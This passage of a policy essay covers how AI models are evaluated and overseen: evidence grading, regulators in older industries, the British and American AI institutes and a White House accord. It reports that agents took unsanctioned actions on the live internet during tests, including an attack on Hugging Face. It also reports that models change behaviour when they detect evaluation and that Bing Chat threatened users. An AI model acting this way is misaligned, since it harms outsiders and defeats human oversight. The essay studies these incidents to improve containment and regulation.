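- publication bias, meaning signs that some results never came out.

Reviewers can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely distortions would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. By a common rule, the rating rises one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels for a fivefold change.

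The next table illustrates how GRADE applies to the claim that AI persuades at least as well as people, assuming that the three experiments with a human comparison assigned participants at random.

| Step | In an experiment | In real life |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | high | high |
| Risk of bias | no change | no change |
| Inconsistency | down one level, because AI's lead over people ranges from −1.8 to +8 points | down one level |
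| Indirectness | no change | down one or two levels, because participants had little at stake and had to pay attention |
| Imprecision | no change | no change |
| Publication bias | unclear | unclear |
| Certainty | moderate | low or very low |

The same experiments support a fairly firm claim about manipulation in the laboratory but only a weak one about manipulation in elections or fraud. Bengio and colleagues separate the two settings but do not grade the evidence for either. A grade of "low certainty" in the executive summary would have made it harder to turn missing evidence into a statement that manipulation is not widespread.

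GRADE fits AI badly mainly because it was designed for treatments that stay the same, such as drugs. AI developers replace their models within months, and each release makes the existing studies less direct evidence about current models. A strict reviewer would therefore keep lowering the rating, however good the studies were. The laboratory trial of novices described earlier has this problem.

A lower rating also does not show which way the evidence is likely to be wrong. One study in the report found that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. If that trend held, a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would shift beliefs by about another 3.6 points. Experiments on older models would then understate the risk, but a reader could easily mistake low certainty for low risk.

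Another difficulty is that GRADE deals with average effects, whereas a single case can settle some questions about AI. For example, no randomised trial is needed to show that AI can help find serious flaws in real software, because Google's Big Sleep agent has already helped find a critical one in a widely used database engine. GRADE also has no obvious starting grade for forecasts or benchmark scores.

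A review body could still adapt the system by giving one grade for the models that researchers tested and another for current models, naming the newest model covered, and stating what new result would reopen the question. Medicine already has "living" reviews, which reviewers update as studies appear. The interim updates to the AI report do some of this, but they cover only selected topics and come out less often than new models.

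### Whether to wait for strong evidence

Even a perfect grading system can only assess evidence that someone has produced and released. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can therefore prevent governments from ever getting it. They were responding to politicians and researchers who wanted a high standard of proof. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies.

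Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased. Developers control much of the data and can choose what to disclose. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, but Microsoft never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Technology companies also fund or employ many AI researchers, and some effects on society are hard to measure in a laboratory. Requiring strong evidence before any action therefore favours the companies that hold it.

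Past experience is a poor guide to rare disasters too. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. If each launch carried the same independent risk, nine successes would have ruled out only failure rates above about 28%, with 95% confidence.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI to the way the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison shows that companies can abuse such calls, but not that everyone who makes them is acting in bad faith, and they warn against treating people who want evidence-based policy as a single group. Weak evidence is also a problem for a rule that bans or restricts a technology, since the rule could do more harm than good.

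Their answer is that governments can make developers produce the evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process regulation, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Uncertainty may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce the label. For AI, they list 15 measures that would produce information, among them:

- registration of frontier models with the government, including models that the developer uses only internally;
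- risk assessments by the developer and by an independent third party;
- monitoring after release and prompt reports of serious incidents;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- publication of redacted documents, with full versions for the authorities.

Mandatory records matter because voluntary ones can be selective. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a possible fault could later help an opponent in court. Without a duty to document dangers, a company has a reason to write down as little as possible.

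Casper and colleagues expect these duties to be much lighter than substantive rules, and note that leading developers have already promised to meet some of the most demanding duties. Their argument is convincing for registration, which is mostly paperwork. Independent assessments are a much heavier burden, so they still need to be proportionate. The evidence also has to reach people who can interpret it, or nobody will use it.

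The two sides are closer than they appear, because requiring developers to share information is a much smaller commitment than restricting a model. Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group for the 2026 report, which acknowledges that developers have incentives to withhold important information.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established a second review body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). They serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its remit is wider than the AI Safety Report's, which narrowed in 2026 to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in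 July 2026, also covered the economy, human rights and culture, and a fuller report is due in 2027. Ressa said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This standard makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it could exclude an early warning that experts still dispute.

In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. In the accompanying announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Seven months earlier, the AI Safety Report had stated that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. New evidence explains part of the difference, but the report and the panel also define loss of control differently. In the report, it means that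 systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The panel's broader definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

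## Who tests in older industries

Scientific reviews can only use tests that somebody has run, so governments also have to decide who should run them. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and financial products faced that decision long before AI, and some of their choices ended in disaster. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine such regulatory regimes to work out which AI tests governments should run themselves and how many staff they would need.

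### Nine regimes compared

Stein and colleagues started with sectors that governments classify as critical infrastructure, kept those with many new patents, and picked a typical product or security system in each. Eight of the nine cases are American. The ninth, large online platforms, comes from the EU because the United States has less auditing of this kind.

They divided each audit into three steps: setting the rules and methods, collecting evidence, and judging it. They then rated each industry as low, medium or high on seven features. Four of these make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how much harm outsiders could suffer, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are how far a few firms dominate the market, how scarce the testers' skills are, and how much public attention the industry gets.

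| Regime, from most to least public involvement | Steps the public body takes part in | Average rating (1 = low, 3 = high) | Public staff, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | all three | 2.7 | 36 |
| Aircraft safety | all three | 2.4 | 1,822 |
| Medical software | all three | 2.3 | 1,207 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | all three | 2.0 | 50 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | two | 1.9 | no reliable figure |
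| Cybersecurity of power grids | rules only | 1.9 | 11 |
| Radio devices | rules only | 1.4 | 8 |
| Company accounts | rules only | 1.4 | 2 |
| Credit ratings of securities | rules only | 1.5 | 30 |

Public bodies do more of the testing where the ratings are higher. Across the nine cases, the rank correlation between public involvement and the average rating is about 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Criticality alone is a weaker predictor of public involvement. Radio devices score the same as online platforms on those four features, yet private firms test the radios. A few companies dominate the platform market, whereas radio devices are too numerous and varied for officials to test them all.

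Nine cases are too few to prove much, and some of the measures are crude. For example, Stein and colleagues measured public attention by counting Google News results. They describe who tests in each industry but don't measure whether the testing works. Instead, they assume that a regime works well if its testers suit the industry's conditions, which is doubtful for aircraft.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the tests for critical risks, especially tests that need sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could run standard benchmarks and check how companies manage risk and security. Brundage and colleagues would leave more to private auditors, because AI changes quickly and demands specialist skills, and because a single government tester could gain too much power. Both groups want public authorities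 to accredit private auditors and punish negligent ones. Stein and colleagues have the stronger case on weapons tests, since a public body can more easily get the security clearances these may need.

### How many staff a public tester needs

To estimate staffing for AI, Stein and colleagues divided each industry's public staff by its revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for American generative AI in 2024. The aviation regulator had 1,822 relevant staff for an industry worth about $63 billion, or 29 per billion dollars, which implies about 720 staff for AI. The same calculation for medical devices gives about 160. They concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people.

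This is a rough guide at best. If AI revenue quadrupled, the estimate would too, even if companies released no more models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue may not track the demand for audits. Their estimate for company accounts is also misleading, because it counts two officials who oversee the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board but leaves out the board's own staff of hundreds, who inspect the audit firms. Overseeing private auditors therefore takes far more people than the table shows.

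Stein and colleagues also asked 11 experts how much work particular AI tests would take. If the risks proved high, expert red-teaming of one model could soon need 10 to 100 people for a month. Automated benchmarks would need one to three people for a week. These figures are more useful to a new evaluation body because they depend on the work it plans to do, though the experts stressed how uncertain their estimates were.

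The paper dates from 2024, and a revised version from 2025, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, kept the main conclusions. Governments have since done some of what it recommended, though not necessarily because of it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) described the AI safety institutes as acting as public auditors. The EU's AI Office gained the power to demand information and evaluate models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that California passed a law in September 2026 letting the state recognise private evaluators, and that Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Funding has changed less. Stein and colleagues wanted a mix of public money and industry fees, but developers still mostly choose whether to invite or pay their own evaluators.

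### Medicines: the company runs the trial

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new medicine pays for the clinical trials and runs them or hires a contractor to run them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block a trial before it starts and reviews the results before the medicine goes on sale. The company knows the drug best, but the FDA employs doctors, chemists and statisticians who can reanalyse data on individual patients. Its inspectors can also visit the hospitals that took part.

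Companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of these reviews. This gives the FDA some reason to keep the industry happy, for instance by working quickly. But a company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot hire a different regulator.

The FDA gained most of its powers after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. The manufacturer had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required it to. A 1938 law made companies show that new drugs were safe, but an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Around 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly demanded better evidence on thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Her objections kept it off general sale in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit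 approval.

Companies could still publish favourable trials and withhold the others. The FDA also approved drugs before anyone knew how they would affect large numbers of people over many years. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A 2007 law made companies register most later-stage trials in a public database and report the results. It also gave the FDA more power to order studies after approval.

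### Aircraft: the manufacturer checks on the regulator's behalf

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before the aircraft can carry passengers, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer. The FAA authorized Boeing employees to judge whether the company's designs met FAA rules. The agency has delegated work for more than 50 years because it has limited staff and the manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft. It was supposed to delegate checks on well-understood or low-risk designs and stay directly involved in critical or novel ones.

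The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing itself. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an inquiry by the committee's Democratic staff, Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Each time, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had let MCAS act on readings from a single sensor and had not told pilots that the software existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly,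 and considered the result catastrophic.

Four of the authorised Boeing employees knew about the 2012 test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 one authorised employee raised concerns within Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA either. Some of these omissions broke no rule because the employees had no duty to pass on the information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

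Apart from the problems with delegation, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The FAA's penalties were also small relative to Boeing's profits. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 enforcement investigations, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The company had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations.

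Aircraft safety ranks second for public involvement in Stein and colleagues' comparison. But according to official data cited by the House committee, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. The FAA kept the final decision but had often not seen the evidence it needed. An audit by the OIG, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The FAA still did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

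Part of the difficulty was that Boeing certified the MAX as a change to a design from 1967, so the review concentrated on the differences. Experts told a committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation that treating it as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. The House committee's staff thought a wider review might have revealed how MCAS could interact with other systems and overwhelm the pilots. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody can rerun the certification to check. When a developer adds tools or abilities to a model that has already passed its tests, AI evaluators face a similar choice between testing only the changes and testing the whole system again.

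Even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests during the MAX's recertification, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information, gave the FAA more control over which employees could act for it, and better protected those employees from interference. In June 2026 two of the watchdog's 14 recommendations were still open, including one to update the rule on changed designs. A later audit of Boeing's production also found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

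### Credit ratings and company accounts: the client chooses the judge

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that sold the debt. By the 2000s, banks were bundling thousands of home loans into complicated securities and paying for ratings on them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire one that gave a favourable answer.

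The credit rating agencies employed specialist analysts but relied on the banks for information about the loans. Their models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. Many investors could not check the ratings, and financial regulations encouraged them to hold highly rated securities. After house prices fell, Moody's downgraded most of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

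The main reform, a 2010 law, required annual inspections of credit rating agencies and told regulators to rely less on ratings. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to complex securities, but the final law asked for a study first, and the board was never created. Sellers of securities still usually choose and pay the agency that rates them, so the conflict of interest remains.

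Company auditing has a similar history. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created the oversight board whose staff the estimate above leaves out, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors.

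Koivula and Tlaie want AI developers to pay into a common fund that would select the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would be roughly $10 million to $50 million. They also propose that assessors rotate between companies so that no assessor depends on one client.

### Boilers: private inspectors who gained public standing

Private inspection has a better record where the people who pay for it also suffer when it fails. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 business owners then formed an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. German states later accepted inspections by such associations in place of checks by their own officials. The work of TÜV organisations now includes inspecting vehicles and certifying medical devices.

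Factory owners wanted honest inspections because an explosion could destroy their own property and raise the association's insurance costs. AI developers have a weaker incentive, since much of the harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on other people. Liability and insurance could shift more of the cost to developers. Koivula and Tlaie accept that insurers would find covering such harm difficult, because an AI disaster could affect many places at once.

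### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aircraft inspectors can check a design against detailed rules, and drug reviewers can compare patients who took a medicine with those who did not, but AI has no settled standard for how safe a model must be. Kalkar and colleagues note that American states and the federal government have not yet agreed on the criteria that private verifiers would apply. Without a standard, a regulator cannot easily tell whether a private tester did its job. This strengthens the case for having government test for the most serious and least understood risks itself, as the FAA was supposed to review novel designs itself.

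AI models also change much faster than medicines. The FDA takes many months to review a medicine after years of trials, and an AI developer may replace its model in that time. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each finding should cover a stated version, use and set of conditions, and that evaluators should reassess the system when these change. The FDA already applies a version of this rule by approving medicines for particular uses. But a medicine's ingredients stay the same between reviews, while AI evaluators would repeatedly have to decide how much old evidence still applies.

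There are also few competent testers. TÜV could recruit from a large engineering profession, whereas only a few dozen organisations evaluate advanced AI. Rotating testers is difficult if only one or two can test for a particular danger, and a regulator may hesitate to ban a bad tester that it cannot replace. Even auditing has this problem, since only four very large accounting firms remained after Arthur Andersen collapsed.

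Finally, an AI test can harm people who aren't involved in it. Medical trials put volunteers at risk, but OpenAI agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. Detailed results can also show attackers how to misuse a model. AI evaluators therefore need secure, isolated systems, and cannot always publish as much as medical researchers do.

### Lessons that still apply

Who chooses the tester matters more than who pays. Drug companies help fund the FDA and debt issuers pay rating agencies, but only the issuers can choose who assesses them. An AI regulator could collect fees from developers and assign the testers itself, though it would have few evaluators to choose from.

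A regulator also needs its own experts and access to the original evidence. FDA reviewers can reanalyse a company's data, whereas the FAA knew too little about MCAS to question Boeing's conclusions. AI developers will probably have to run many of their own tests because they have the models, the computing power and the staff. Regulators could require them to register important tests in advance and report every result, confidentially where publication would be dangerous. This would make it harder for developers to hide a bad result or keep changing a test until the model passed.

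People who test inside a company should be required to report serious safety concerns directly to the regulator, and protected when they do. Boeing's authorised employees had access and expertise, but the FAA still did not receive some of their most important information. An outside evaluator working inside an AI company could be in the same position if the company controls the evaluator's access and decides what the evaluator may disclose.

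## Testing by agreement: the British and American government institutes

A government institute does not depend on developers for income, so it should be able to report bad news more easily than a hired evaluator. But the British and American institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and neither has the legal power to block a release.

### The British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is a government body, but no law gives it powers over developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, pointed out that because cooperation is voluntary, a developer may keep a new model from the institute until after release, stay silent about an incident, or carry on when its own safety assessment differs from the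 institute's.

The British AI Security Institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year. That estimate comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British figure. The British institute has described its team as one of the largest of its kind in the world.

The institute looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. One sign is how much computing power a developer used in training, since more computing power tends to produce a more capable model. The institute accepts that this could miss a dangerous model, such as a smaller one built for a specialised purpose.

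The British institute concentrates on four areas: misuse for hacking or for chemical and biological weapons, effects on people and society, agents that act with little human oversight, and the strength of safeguards. It chose them mainly because the possible harm is large, but also to avoid repeating other testers' work. A state tester has an advantage in some of these areas because it can use secret information about real attackers.

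To connect test results to harm, the institute maps the steps by which an ability could lead to damage, for example from skill at coding to an attack on a power station. It then aims to identify the level of ability that would be dangerous and to state in advance which test results would show that a model had reached it. When it described this method in 2024, it had only begun to set such thresholds. Committing to them in advance helps stop the institute's evaluators from explaining away a worrying result, but it does not constrain what the developer decides.

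The map of harm also affects how the institute designs a test. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should be ones such a person would write, ideally taken from records of inexperienced people using AI. If the worry is a skilled and well-funded group, the testers should work harder to draw out the model's abilities. The institute also found that models' results vary greatly between types of hacking, so a poor result in one type is weak evidence of how a model will do in the others.

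The British institute publishes some of its results, including early tests of four large models, and gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. Other testers can therefore examine and reuse its methods, except for details that could help an attacker.

### Several kinds of test on one model

The institute's hacking tests in 2026 show what different kinds of test can add. In many of them, the agent searches for a hidden "flag". These tests can isolate particular skills, and a computer can score them. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to combine many skills in one long attack. On a range with 32 steps, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

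A calculation shows why short tasks might not have revealed this difference. Suppose the steps are independent, and an agent has one try at each and the same chance, *p*, of completing it. Its chance of completing all 32 is *p*³².

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the chance of finishing the range, though the gain would look minor on a set of short tasks. The table is only an illustration, because real agents can retry a failed step. Short tasks are still useful because they can show which skill is keeping a model from finishing.

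Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement well. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the later one. Even if the two versions were equally good, the later one would get at least six of the nine total successes about 18% of the time. The results do clearly show that Mythos Preview could finish the attack. That may matter most to a defender, since an attacker can try again, although failed attempts on a real network might alert the target.

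Neither kind of task measures how much a model helps novices or how strong its safeguards are, so a high score on the range is a good reason to start the slower human trials and expert red-teaming.

### When a test reaches the live internet

In August 2026 the institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). At this rate, an evaluator making 20 similar runs would have an 82% chance of seeing at least one such action, and evaluators often make far more than 20. The rate will differ between models and tasks, but testers cannot rely on an agent to stay within its assignment, so they need containment that works even when the agent tries to leave.

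On 16 October, the American government published ten voluntary practices for people who train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the government's standards agency and two of its security agencies drew them up. Under these practices, operators should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They should give an agent only the access it needs, discard the computing environment after one use, and pass all outside traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed addresses. They also need a quick way to stop the agent, and should start a run only after their leadership is satisfied with a risk assessment.

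The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks the operator's limits. They have a separate term for near-misses, which evaluators should record carefully. If a gateway blocks every escape attempt, counting only successful escapes would make the agent look well behaved. The definition mostly excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. This helps researchers identify the cause, but the damage to an outsider would be the same, so an evaluator needs to prevent both kinds of action.

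Strict isolation can make a test less realistic. A real attacker can download tools and look things up, so an agent cut off from the internet may appear weaker than it is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. An obviously artificial environment might encourage this. An evaluator can put copies of useful websites inside the isolated network, and should report what the agent could not access. For a government institute that removes safeguards to test hacking, avoiding an attack on a real organisation is well worth some loss of realism.

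### The American centre

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department under President Biden. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) reports that it now largely studies threats to national security, such as hacking and biological weapons, and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

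The centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in addition to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, the centre had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI plan. It reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

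Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so the government can combine AI expertise with secret knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that private testers would rarely have. Classified testing is also harder for outsiders to check.

Very little of the centre's work now reaches the public. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had started asking why in August. The total of 40 evaluations shows that the centre has been active, but customers and legislators cannot learn from it which models were dangerous or whether their developers fixed anything. By contrast, the American road safety agency runs crash tests on cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

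The centre has also lost two directors. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent agency now runs it temporarily. Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political pressure could weaken the centre's findings, while others think closer contact with the president could bring it influence and money. The former officials spoke anonymously and the AP's report gives no example of an altered finding, but the centre's silence makes interference hard to rule out.

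Its budget would be small even for a stable organisation. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per employee, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a large country might need hundreds of people.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | the institute designs its tests, but developers decide what risk to accept | the same, with instructions from the Commerce Secretary |
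| Who tests? | the institute | the centre, with help from other agencies |
| Who pays? | government, roughly $80 million a year | government, $10 million a year |
| Who sees the results? | government and developers, with some publication | government and developers, with publication halted by November 2026 |
| Who can act on them? | the developer | the developer |

### What agreement buys and what it costs

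Voluntary testing can start quickly. The British institute dates its work from November 2023, and about a year later it had tested several models before release. A legal regime takes longer because legislators have to pass a law and officials then write the rules. Under the strongest of the American bills discussed below, most measures would take effect only after 18 months, long enough for several new generations of models to appear.

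Agreement may also make developers more open. A company has some reason to show its problems to a tester that will help fix them and cannot fine it. The British institute presents itself as a "constructive partner" to developers as well as an independent check, and the Commons committee credited voluntary cooperation with making the institute's work possible. This benefit is hard to measure, since nobody outside the companies knows what they withhold. A legal duty to hand over a model would at least guarantee some access.

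The main weakness of testing by agreement is that a developer can refuse. The company whose model most needs testing may be the least willing to offer it, so a good record among volunteers does not show that the whole industry is safe. Meta, for instance, was not among the five companies that Hatheway listed in May as having agreements. Once an open-weight model is public, anyone can download and run it, so the institutes can test it without permission. But by then the developer cannot recall the copies people have already made.

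A new government can also change what a voluntary tester looks for, as happened at the American centre. Putting an institute into law makes this harder. In June a House committee approved a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law could protect the centre's existence and basic duties, but would not by itself stop officials from delaying a report. Requiring the centre to publish its results, or to send them to Congress when publication would be dangerous, would help prevent such delays.

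Finally, the institutes' findings are not binding. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November about AI systems that help to build their successors. In the letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. It thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed that this was highly uncertain.

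The letter had an unusually large effect for a technical briefing. Burnham cited it to a parliamentary committee the next day and asked the institute to publish it. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The institute will propose international standards for them to discuss. But Burnham could only ask the companies to be transparent and offer them the institute's help with testing. An institute with no powers can greatly influence a government that may still have no means of acting on what it learns.

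Under Rost's definition, an organisation is accountable if a competent body can see what it does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. Voluntary testing partly meets the first condition. Testers can discuss concerns with the developer, but they cannot force it to answer or impose consequences.

### Whether the British tester should also regulate

The British institute does not argue directly for keeping itself separate from regulation, but its account of its work supports doing so. A body that issued licences would constantly have to certify systems as safe, and the institute thought the science was too young to support that. Developers might also become more guarded with such a body. Unlike a separate tester, a regulator that had approved a model would have a reason to play down later evidence that the approval was a mistake.

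These are reasons to keep the institute separate from a regulator, but not reasons to have no regulator. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator in September 2026. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator that would be separate from the institute. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out the proposal. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting rules. The regulator could:

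- require independent checks of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit a release;
- suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control.

The committee based its case partly on evidence from developers and their former employees. Developers said they would not release unsafe models, but they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. The committee therefore also wants compulsory reports of incidents and near-misses, and better protection for whistleblowers.

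Under a strict separation, a British regulator that could not see the institute's full results, or lacked staff who understood them, could end up as poorly informed as the American aviation regulator was about the 737 MAX. But if the regulator automatically received everything, developers would have less reason to speak freely to the institute, and the separation would protect little. Parliament could resolve this by making access to models and serious test results compulsory while keeping informal advice confidential. This would give up some openness in exchange for certainty about the most important evidence, which seems worthwhile now that models can complete long attacks on their own.

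Britain's limited reach is a harder problem. The committee noted that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could stop these companies from offering a model in Britain, but it would struggle to pause training abroad. The proposed power over training would matter most for work done in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Because of this limited reach, the committee also wants an international convention. The EU, a much larger market, has already given its AI Office binding powers.

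The British government had not committed to the committee's full plan by the end of November. In October it had announced changes to existing legislation and a new approach to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). Burnham's principles include independent experts who can check how developers manage risk, but leave open whether developers would have to give those experts access.

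### The White House accord

The American government has so far relied on voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on how models behave, especially to prevent cyberattacks. The accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force. President Trump has described the approach as "self-policing".

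On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group began work in mid-October and told developers to report incidents. Its report is therefore due around mid-February 2027.

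When Trump created the group, nothing gave it a role in enforcing the accord. It has since become the place where the companies and the government discuss how to carry it out. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced several dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and will announce a process for stopping models from entering other systems in unexpected ways;
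- by 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for its internal controls;
- by the same date, it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is following the accord.

The dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its word, which the original promises did not. But each company can still choose its auditor, and the standards due by the end of January are internal, so a company could meet every date with a weak standard and a friendly auditor. There is also no penalty for missing a date. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, might be able to challenge a company that plainly lied in a public promise, but this would not help if the promise was too vague and the company kept it.

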